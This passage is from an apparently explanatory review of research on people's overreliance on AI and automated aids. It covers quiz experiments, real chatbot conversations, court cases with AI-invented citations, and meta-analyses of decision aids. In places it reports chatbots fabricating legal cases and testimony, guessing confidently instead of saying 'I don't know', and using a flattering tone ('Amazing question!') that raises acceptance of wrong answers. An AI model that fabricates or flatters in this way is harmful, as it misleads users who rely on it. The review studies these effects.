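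Participants could always decline to answer. In some conditions they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Share of questions people declined | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 36% | 6% | | |
| **Second** | 44% | 3% | | |
| **Third** | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
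| **Fourth** | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| **Fifth** | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people had to ask for the AI's answer. In the fifth, it appeared automatically, as summaries now do above many search results, and the effect was the same.

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. With no money at stake, they were right on 9.2% of the questions, compared with 27.5% for people without it. They would have got about three times as many right without the AI. Only the third experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people without the AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100, and people with it rated theirs at 75.9.

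In the fourth experiment, reminding people of the payments before each question reduced the number of times they asked the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. People with the AI still got 76% of the questions wrong, got 16% right and declined 8%. They lost an average of 6 cents a question, while people without the AI lost about half a cent because they declined far more often.

Relying on the chatbot could have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it was not because the advice was nearly always wrong. The participants did not know the advice was so unreliable, and a film question looks like something a chatbot would know. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. It is reasonable for someone with a vague memory of a yellow shirt to defer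 to a source they expect to be right 80% of the time, even if the source turns out to be wrong.

The experiments show that how often people follow wrong answers depends heavily on whether the model responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. People who remember nothing about a film know they can't remember it, but that no longer keeps them from accepting an answer once the model gives a confident one.

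### Looking elsewhere for the answer

Yazan and colleagues let their 199 participants open other browser tabs, as people can in daily life, and used a browser extension to record the pages they visited. Of these participants, 82 consulted an ordinary website for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some but not all. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. Those who trusted chatbots less checked more, and people were somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

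The rational-reliance view does not easily explain this result. Selective checking saves effort only if people check the answers that are more likely to be wrong, but these people mostly seem to have followed a personal policy for when to check. They may have had no better option, since nothing in the wrong answers indicated an error.

Visiting ordinary websites did not measurably improve people's accuracy either, probably because of how the questions were chosen. Yazan and colleagues looked for facts on which search results conflict and used the most common misleading result as the chatbot's wrong answer, so anyone who searched was likely to find the same mistake again. Under the checking rule, people lost little by skipping these checks, which took time and were unlikely to catch an error. Consulting a second AI tool was associated with higher accuracy, mostly because it confirmed answers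 that were already right.

Half the participants used a version of the chatbot that included emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When the answer was wrong, this version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it, although the evidence for this is fairly weak. A friendly tone doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, so there seems to be no good reason to respond to it.

Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do about it. They did no better than people who used their usual resources, although the models did much better when they answered alone. Blanchard and colleagues also review a study in which adding explanations to a model's answers, which can make checking seem unnecessary, made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Adding sources, which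 make answers easier to check, made people rely less on wrong ones.

### What people question in real conversations

Participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead studied 489,283 replies that people sent to chatbots in real conversations. In 368,644 of them, the person was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. People asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these replies, and continued without doing so in the rest.

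Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were wrong, so the 71% figure does not measure how often people were too trusting. If the great majority of answers were right, questioning 29% of them may be more than enough. Someone who looked the answer up elsewhere and then carried on also counts as having accepted it. The analysis leaves out people who read an answer and never replied, and one of the two collections consists of conversations that people chose to make public. A language model sorted the replies. When a person checked a sample of those it had marked as checking or disputing an answer, about nine in ten labels were right.

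How often people question a chatbot varies by task. Among longer conversations, people questioned it unusually often in 14.0% of those about technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. Wrong technical advice often fails visibly when a user tries it, whereas a paragraph with a false statement may still read well. This fits the attention view's claim that people check more after they notice a failure, although people may also care less about accuracy when they want help with a letter.

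The answers gave people little to check. A search for phrases that invoke research, experts or reports found them in 31.9% of answers, but some matches were irrelevant and the true share was probably nearer 21%. Only 1.33% of answers contained a web address, so claims of outside support were still many times more common than links a reader could follow. Many of those who wanted to check asked the same chatbot whether it was sure, which is a poor substitute for consulting an independent source.

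### Invented cases in court

A lawyer, or anyone else with access to a legal database, can find out within minutes whether a cited decision exists. Even so, Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists 2,184 decisions in which a court or tribunal dealt with material that an AI had invented, most often a nonexistent case. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October 2026 and found 1,492 decisions from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. The number involving American lawyers was 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

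The first well-known case was Mata v. Avianca, in which a New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty in 2023 after lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The court found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements. Conscious avoidance means they had reason to doubt the cases and chose not to look into them, which is different from failing to notice a problem.

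False material from language models can get past several people. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, three lawyers broke professional rules over one brief in Delaware. The judge penalised two and spared the third, who said he had received the brief at the last minute. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia sent a case back to the trial court after both a prosecutor and a judge had relied on invented legal authorities, according to Charlotin. ChatGPT has also made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

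This behaviour is hard to justify on the rational-reliance view. Suppose looking up a citation takes three minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $15. The median sum is $3,000 among the American decisions that involve lawyers and include a sum of money. With a loss of that size at stake, the check is worth making if more than one citation in 200 is both invented and found out. The true threshold is lower, since the sum leaves out the damage to the client and to the lawyer's reputation. The calculation is different for people without a lawyer, who may have no access to a legal database and may not know that chatbots invent cases.

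These decisions show that lawyers sometimes file invented citations, even though checking is easy and the consequences are serious. The rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed. Social Science Space suggests that the known cases are a tiny fraction of American litigation, but also that courts miss some.

The growth in the list is just as hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the list at 712 decisions in late December 2025, so it tripled in less than ten months. Lawyers may have become more careless, more of them may have used AI with the same care as before, or judges and opponents may have started looking for fabricated material. The list includes warnings as well as penalties, and only 116 of the 587 entries involving American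 lawyers record a professional sanction.

Figures for how often the tools are wrong do not show how often people follow their wrong answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which research tools sold to lawyers gave invented or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. Both evaluations tested older models and measured their output before any lawyer had looked at it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 drafting tasks and found no steady improvement. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

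### Law students, consultants and programmers

Experiments can measure the rate because researchers know who used AI and can examine everyone's work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to complete legal tasks with a research tool that retrieves real sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students with the retrieval tool submitted about as many fabrications as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced some new ones.

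This result balances the court decisions, because it suggests that the extra risk can be close to zero with a suitable tool. However, the students knew they were in a study and did not have a practising lawyer's deadlines. The researchers assigned students to the two tools at random, and one tool led to more fabrications than the other, which also supports the design view.

Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota later ran a trial with about 100 law students. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early in their work performed better even after it was taken away, so using it probably hadn't stopped them from thinking.

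Encountering invented citations may make people more careful. John, Singh and Panachakel surveyed 380 Indian law students for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). Students who had come across invented citations several times rated how much they checked at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The attention view predicts this difference, but it is also possible that careful students find more invented citations because they check more.

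In the best-known business experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those who worked without AI. On tasks that suited the model, using it improved their work. The two kinds of task looked about equally difficult, so the consultants had little way of knowing when to be careful.

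The evidence on programming is older and mixed. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 student programmers write a shopping list program in C, and found that an assistant raised the rate of critical security bugs by no more than about 10%. Neither experiment measured how many people accepted planted faulty code, so the results can't be compared with the rates for the puzzles. Both experiments used assistants far weaker than today's, and programmers now spend much of their time approving coding agents' actions instead of accepting single suggestions.

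### What to expect as models improve

A better model gives fewer wrong answers, but it may still guess when it lacks the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues note that language models tend not to express uncertainty even in such cases.

The number of wrong answers users see depends heavily on how often a model guesses. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 hard questions. One gives wrong answers to 24 of the other 40 and declines the rest. The other gives two wrong answers and declines 38. A user who believes every answer would accept 24 errors from the first model and two from the second. The design view predicts that making models guess less often will reduce overreliance more than any appeal to users to be careful. The experiments on film questions give this view some support, since participants rarely said "I don't know" once a model had answered for them.

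The other three views all predict that people will check less as models get better, whether from habit, because they see fewer failures, or because each check prevents less harm. A fall in checking would therefore not show which view is right. A better test would be whether people check more when they turn from a trivial question to one that could cost them their savings.

People who check a model's answers less can still accept fewer errors if the model is wrong less often. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions and people follow 80% of its wrong answers, so they accept eight errors in every 100 questions. If its successor is wrong on 2% and people follow 95% of its wrong answers, they accept about two. An experiment with planted errors would show that people had become less careful, even though they were accepting about a quarter as many errors in ordinary use. They would be worse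 off only if they also began using the new model for work in which a mistake does more than about four times as much harm.

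## How large is the effect overall, and does it hold outside the laboratory?

The best pooled estimate is that people are about a quarter more likely to make a wrong decision when an aid gives them wrong advice than when they have no aid. This estimate comes from four small medical experiments, the newest from 2009. Later reviews cover far more research, but they either don't pool results or pool outcomes other than responses to wrong advice.

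### Four experiments and a risk ratio

Goddard screened 13,821 papers and included 74 studies, 30 in health care and 26 in aviation. Most found that decision aids improved overall performance. Studies of software that marks suspicious areas on scans had mixed results on harm. In four of them, inaccurate software made readers both miss more problems and raise more false alarms. In others, one kind of error rose and the other fell, and a few found no automation bias.

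Goddard pooled only four of the 74 studies, chosen for their quality and similar methods. Each study compared people who had wrong output from a computer with people who did the same task without it. The pooled result is a risk ratio, which is the risk of an error in the first group divided by the risk in the second. Suppose 10 of 50 doctors misread a heart trace on their own (20%), and 15 of another 50 misread it when a computer's wrong reading is printed at the top (30%). The risk ratio is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, so the wrong reading raises the risk by half. A ratio of 1 would mean the wrong reading made no difference.

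Across the four experiments, people made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases with wrong advice (54%) and in 172 of 407 without it (42%). The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Three of the experiments, led by Hillson, Tsai and Southern, were on electrocardiograms, and the fourth, led by Sowan, was on nurses checking orders for drug infusions.

| | Wrong without the aid | Wrong with bad advice | Risk ratio | Share of right answers lost |
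|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hillson, 1995** | 70% | 87% | 1.24 | 57% |
| **Tsai, 2003** | 43% | 52% | 1.19 | 15% |
| **Sowan, 2006** | 40% | 53% | 1.31 | 21% |
| **Southern, 2009** | 26% | 40% | 1.57 | 20% |

The risk ratios differ no more than chance would explain, but the harm looks much less uniform when measured as the share of right answers lost to bad advice (last column). Hillson's participants lost more than half of their right answers and Tsai's physicians lost only 15%, although the two risk ratios are almost the same. Hillson's ratio could not have gone above 1.43 because the participants were wrong so often on their own. Over all four experiments the loss was about 20%, somewhat less than the one-third loss that several of the experiments with clinicians found.

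A risk ratio is also hard to apply to a different job without knowing how often people in that job make mistakes unaided. People in these experiments were wrong 42% of the time without help, so a ratio of 1.26 means about one extra mistake for every nine pieces of wrong advice. If they had been wrong only 1% of the time, the same ratio would mean about one extra mistake for every 385.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every decision as independent, but Tsai's 360 readings came from only 30 physicians. Sowan compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones, so the format may explain part of the difference it found. Four studies are too few to show whether researchers who found no effect left their results unpublished.

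Goddard also lists four studies with no control group, in which clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of all cases after using a computer decision aid. These rates are similar to the 5.2% in Goddard's own prescribing experiment and the 7% among pathology experts, which are also shares of all cases. In one of the four studies, clinicians changed 7% of their answers from right to wrong but 28% from wrong to right, so their accuracy rose from 29% to 50%.

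### Reviews that do not pool

The attention view predicts the most errors when people have several tasks. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis, when the aid's output was hard to check. They concluded that mental load matters more than the number of tasks. This fits the shortcut and rational-reliance views, which both link checking to the effort it takes, but few of the studies they reviewed had compared the errors with a control group. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, neither more complex scenarios nor interruptions affected the errors, so the role of load is not settled.

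Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of AI aids with a total of 19,774 participants. The most common measure was agreement with wrong recommendations, which includes mistakes that people would have made anyway. Romeo and Conti did not calculate a pooled figure, and the studies varied too much in design for one to mean much.

Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people an algorithm's score to help them decide whether to end teachers' contracts. Participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a similar score had a Dutch-sounding one. They followed the advice when it fit a stereotype. Averaging over all the teachers could make this look like moderate, sensible reliance on the algorithm.

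The share of studies that report overreliance does not show how often it occurs either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that 10 of 57 studies described overreliance or related biases, but the other 47 would include any study that never examined how clinicians responded to wrong advice. Romeo and Conti's review has the opposite problem because it included only studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance.

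### Falling short of the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. It compared them using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

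People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23). Where the AI is the better of the two, the second figure is closer to a measure of underreliance than of overreliance. Someone who accepts every answer scores the same as the AI, so people can score lower only by changing more of its right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

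One of the experiments shows both patterns. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with an AI that was 73% accurate, so they would have scored four points higher by accepting all of its answers. On photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and the same kind of AI was 73% accurate, but together they reached 90%. People must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors the AI made per 100 photographs.

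The contrast held across the whole collection. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. As AI improves, people's corrections will make results worse on more tasks.

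The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers audited only 30 at each stage. However, a second agent built on a different model family agreed well with the first. The similarity to the 2024 results is notable because hardly any of the studies were in that collection.

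Results varied widely around these averages. In both comparisons, about 93% of the variation between the 2026 results was beyond what chance would produce, so a particular aid in one office could do much better than average or could do harm. Results tended to be better when people and AI did different parts of a job, which fits the design view, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

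The two analyses show that in a typical experiment, the good advice helped people more than the bad advice hurt them. That balance depends on how often the AI was wrong, and in many experiments the researchers chose that error rate. Neither analysis estimates how often people follow wrong advice.

### The dispute about planted errors

The share of wrong advice in these experiments ranges from 12% for Skitka's monitor to about half for Shaw and Nave's chatbot. Researchers plant so many errors because rare errors would take many more participants to study. If an aid were wrong once in 200 cases and each participant saw 40 cases, most participants would never see an error, and observing 100 errors would take 500 participants.

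Supporters of the rational-reliance view can argue that this exaggerates the harm. A participant who expects an aid to be about as good as a commercial product, and trusts it accordingly, looks gullible only because the experimenter has secretly made the aid much worse. Sánchez makes the related point that the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, rather than how a working product affects them.

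Behaviour that looks careful in an experiment can also be harmful when the aid is accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was wrong in 25% of trials. Participants rejected about 39% of its wrong advice but also 28% of its right advice, so they were right at most 64% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of its advice. If people rejected advice at the same rates with an aid that was right 99% of the time, they would reject about 27 right answers in every 100 cases and, on average, only 0.4 wrong ones.

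But some aids make many errors without experimenters planting them. In the Madrid consultations studied by Cusacovich and colleagues, the cases were hard and the assistant was wrong in more than a third of them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. An aid that is very accurate overall may be this unreliable on the cases that an organisation sends to a person for review.

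The attention view implies that experiments with planted errors understate the problem, because rare errors are the hardest to catch. People often missed the failure in the experiment where the automation failed only once. Frequent errors also make participants more watchful, as a single early failure seems to have done in the life-support simulation. Participants in an experiment with a 30% error rate may therefore be at their most alert.

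Research on people who label images gives this some support. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, and in one study they missed more than half when 10% of the images contained one. Combining several people's labels increased the share missed. If each person misses a target 55% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three will miss it about 57% of the time and a majority of seven about 61%.

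However, people in that study also made the opposite mistake. When 90% of the images contained a target, they reported one in more than half of the images that did not. Fading attention does not easily explain these false alarms. People seem instead to have learned what to expect and favoured that answer when they were unsure, which is partly a sensible use of the odds.

The two sides are also arguing about different quantities. The rational-reliance view is probably right that experiments exaggerate the number of mistakes an aid causes. An aid that is wrong in fewer than 5% of cases cannot spoil as many right answers as the one in Goddard's prescribing experiment did, even if doctors follow every error. But experiments probably also overstate the share of an aid's mistakes that people catch, as the attention view holds. A hospital deciding whether to buy an aid should care mostly about how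 many mistakes it causes, but anyone who counts on a human reviewer as a safeguard needs to know what share the reviewer will catch.

### What a field study would need

Both views predict that people check less as errors become rarer, so to distinguish the two views, researchers would have to vary the value of catching an error as well as the error rate.

Invoice approval would be a suitable job to study, because mistakes are expensive but don't injure anyone. Researchers could randomly assign clerks to aids that are wrong on 0.5%, 5% or 20% of invoices, and plant errors of the same kinds and difficulty in each group. Some invoices would be for small sums and others for very large ones. If clerks are relying on the aid sensibly, those with the best aid should stop checking the small invoices but still catch errors in the large ones. If their attention has drifted, they should miss errors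 in the large ones too, sometimes even with the right document open.

The researchers would need a record of which documents the clerks opened and for how long, and a comparison group working without an aid. To judge whether a skipped check was a mistake, they would also have to measure how long a check takes and how much harm an error does.

A study needs roughly 100 errors for each invoice size to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share that clerks catch. For the aid that is wrong on 0.5% of invoices, that means 20,000 small invoices and 20,000 large ones, which 20 clerks each approving 100 a day could finish in four weeks. The study should run much longer, because the attention view concerns habits that may take months to form.

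The company has to correct the planted errors before it pays anyone, but clerks who hear about each one will learn that errors are common and start looking for them. Researchers would probably have to get the clerks' consent at the start to occasional tests over the following year, correct the errors without telling them, and explain afterwards.

Planting errors in the care of real patients would be much harder to justify. Hospitals could instead study what happens when they replace an aid with a more accurate version. The new version's remaining errors would probably be harder to spot than the old one's, so a fair comparison would include only errors that both versions make. If clinicians catch fewer of these after the upgrade, and the drop is as large for dangerous errors as for trivial ones, that would be good evidence for the attention view.

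## Which people and which working conditions make it worse?

People follow wrong advice more often when they are bad at the task, and they leave more of an aid's errors uncorrected when correcting them takes extra work. The rational-reliance view predicts both effects. It also predicts that people will check more when more is at stake, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Personality seems to matter little, and the results on workload and time pressure conflict.

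### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right about half the time.

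The table covers the easier aircraft, where people had enough information to tell that the AI was wrong. The last row is an estimate based on scores in the practice rounds.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in the practice rounds, without advice** | 52% | 77% |
| **Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice** | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (adjusted)** | 18.2% | 8.3% |
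| **Right answers given up when the AI was wrong (estimate)** | 35% | 10% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how easily both groups were misled, because they include trials where the AI was right. The adjusted figures still include people who were already wrong and had no right answer to give up. If people did as well in the real trials as in the practice trials, the public gave up about a third of their right answers, which is close to the figure for clinicians in several experiments.

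The cadets were less easily misled, but perhaps only because they were better at the task. With two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are too few to measure anyone's skill well. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets. It may have, but this comparison cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

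They also report that people rejected right advice (in 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets) far more often than they followed wrong advice. These percentages are almost certainly too high. The AI was right in only about half the trials, so people would have had to reject nine out of ten pieces of right advice. Cadets who were right 77% of the time cannot have disagreed with right advice nearly that often. The count seems to include cases where people already had the right answer and kept it. Without those cases, the practice scores suggest about 300 real rejections by the public, compared with 143 cases of following wrong advice. For the cadets, the numbers are about 30 and 20, too close to tell which mistake was more common.

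Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when they were told it was still being tested. The description hardly affected how often the public switched. On the rational-reliance view, people should use such information, but here it was worthless because the advice was equally accurate either way.

### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), who found that people with limited knowledge of AI were especially prone to automation bias. People who knew more were better at judging when to follow the AI. Kahn and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence.

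The evidence about people who know a lot about AI is thin. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. One question asked for the types of AI, and the correct answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. These are three ways of training a system, and knowing them would not help anyone recognise an enemy aircraft. The rest of the measure covered how much people had heard about AI, whether they could program, and which AI tools they had used.

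In the West Point comparison, this measure did not predict who followed wrong advice. But the analysis tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a peak among people with a little knowledge.

### Why expertise protects some people and not others

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* notes conflicting evidence on whether experience helps. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, but more experienced airline pilots missed more of the events their automation failed to announce.

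One likely reason is that radiologists have to look at the mammogram anyway, and their knowledge helps them see that a suggested grade does not fit. Pilots' knowledge of engines helps them catch an error only if they look at the gauge, and after years of reliable warnings they may have learned not to.

When people check an AI's output, their knowledge can greatly affect which errors they catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The workers caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for which emissions count, even though the rules were on every screen. Each kind of error appeared in only a few tables, so some of this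 gap may be due to the tables themselves, but nothing else the researchers varied made nearly as much difference.

Experts can also seem less affected by wrong advice than they are. Suppose beginners are right 60% of the time alone and 40% of the time with wrong advice, while experts are right 90% of the time alone and 60% with wrong advice. The experts make fewer mistakes in both conditions, but both groups lose a third of their right answers when the advice is wrong. Researchers therefore need both groups' unaided scores to tell whether expertise protects people from wrong advice, and the radiologist experiment did not include them.

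### Trust, confidence and personality

A week before the task, 1,230 of the online workers answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who liked AI more missed more of its errors and were less accurate overall, even after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Sceptical workers caught more errors but also changed more correct figures.

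The sceptics' advantage may depend on how often the aid was wrong. It was wrong on four of the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored, so suspicion was usually justified. Suppose sceptics catch 80% of wrong figures but wrongly change 40% of right ones, while enthusiasts catch 70% and wrongly change 30%. Enthusiasts then handle 70% of figures correctly, whatever the aid's error rate. Sceptics handle 71% correctly if four figures in seven are wrong, but only 61% if one in 20 is wrong.

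These attitudes may also be hard to change. Seeing three wrong figures in a row at the start did not make workers noticeably more suspicious of the next seven. By contrast, one early failure made students check more in the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues. The online workers may not have realised that the first three figures were wrong.

Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, but no such link appeared in the West Point comparison. The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on general trust in AI, yet more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. The public clearly leaned towards agreeing. Although this belief is a reason to follow AI's advice, the trust score also counted finding AI exciting, which gives people no reason to follow it.

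Self-confidence has the opposite effect. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an AI. Overconfidence may lead people to reject an aid's correct answers as well as its errors.

The evidence on personality is weaker. Skitka gave personality questionnaires to the students who chose between a computer and gauges in written scenarios. In each of the three scenarios, only one trait was significantly linked to preferring the computer: closed-mindedness in the aircraft, discomfort with ambiguity in the car, and a preference for order in the nuclear power station. The correlations were 0.26 or 0.27, so each trait accounted for only about 7% of the variation. Skitka tested at least ten traits in each scenario, and in 30 tests we would expect one or two such results by chance. Still, all three traits come from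 the same questionnaire, which measures how much people want a definite answer, so people who want one more strongly may have a weak but real tendency to prefer the computer.

How much people enjoy effortful thinking may matter more. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who enjoyed it less followed more of the chatbot's wrong answers. The experiments used puzzles with tempting wrong answers that people could reject only by thinking harder, so this trait may matter less in jobs where people catch errors by opening the right document.

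Psychologists have also tried to measure proneness to complacency directly. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a scale for this, based on questions about people's attitudes to everyday automation. A high score indicates a readiness to trust machines, but it is not evidence that someone monitors them poorly.

The same person's checking also varies a lot from one case to the next. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reanalyzed an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which medical students prescribed with the help of alerts. Differences between students accounted for only 23% of the variation in how much of their time they spent reading the drug reference. Some of the rest was chance, but this suggests that employers could gain more by changing working conditions than by choosing naturally careful people.

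### When disagreeing takes extra work

Beck and colleagues varied one of these conditions, the work needed to correct the AI. Half their online workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, with no reliable difference after accounting for the workers' characteristics. The extra work made people more likely to accept the AI's figures, but not noticeably better or worse at judging them.

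Beck and colleagues attribute this to people avoiding effort, and note that survey respondents also learn to give answers that spare them further questions. Workers who had to find the right figure may instead have looked at the table again and realised that the AI had been right. This could explain why they wrongly changed fewer correct figures, but not why they missed more incorrect ones, so some of them probably did avoid the effort.

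The effort of correcting an error is different from the effort of checking for one. A reviewer can be almost sure that an output is wrong and still accept it because fixing it would take ten minutes. Easier checks would not help this reviewer, but an easier way to reject the output might. It could also lead people to reject more correct outputs, and if the aid is very accurate, those rejections could do more harm than the prevented errors would have done.

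### Workload

Lyell and colleagues made their prescribing task harder by raising the number of drugs from three to eight and adding facts about the patient, but this had no significant effect. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous drug in 79.2% of the simple scenarios and 75.0% of the complex ones. In other scenarios, the computer interrupted students while they were reading about a drug and made them calculate a dose, which also had no significant effect.

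The harder task did make students check less thoroughly. When they opened the drug reference, they spent an average of 33.6% of their time reading it in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. Given typical scenario lengths, that is about 55 seconds for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight. Students were still about as likely to open the entry for the dangerous drug in complex scenarios as in simple ones. When the alerts were wrong, 46% of those who opened that entry missed the danger anyway.

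Students who missed dangerous drugs also had a lower mental load than those who caught them. This suggests that they made too little effort, not that the task overwhelmed them. However, finding a problem and working out what to do about it may have raised the load of the students who caught the drugs.

By contrast, a heavier workload made people miss more failures in the three-task flight simulation described earlier. The medical students had no deadline and could finish reading about one drug before turning to the next, whereas people in the flight simulation had to look away from the steering task to check the gauges. Workload may therefore matter mainly when people have to attend to several tasks at once, but neither experiment tested this directly.

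There is little evidence on whether overworked clinicians follow wrong AI advice more often. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Bang, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of workload and burnout among 2,885 health workers who used AI, but none of the studies measured automation bias with a validated instrument.

### Time pressure

People make more mistakes on their own when they have less time to think, so following an aid more often can be sensible. Suppose a luggage screener is right 90% of the time with nine seconds per bag and 75% of the time with half as long, while an aid is right 85% of the time in either case. A screener who can't tell which of the aid's answers are wrong would make fewer mistakes by ignoring the aid with nine seconds per bag and following it with half as long.

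In a 2009 study by Rice and Keller, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, according to a follow-up paper, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. Under time pressure, they tended to follow the aid and did as well as it or better. Following an unreliable aid as readily would make their results worse.

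Rieger and Manzey's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure* reports two experiments in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Time pressure did not improve overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment, perhaps because advice that comes first takes up some of the inspection time.

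Shaw and Nave's time limit did not make people follow more wrong answers either, but it left them less time to consult the chatbot. An aid that simply displays its advice takes hardly any time to consult. The results may therefore conflict because deadlines can reduce the time for different steps: thinking for oneself, consulting the aid or checking its advice.

### Money and accountability

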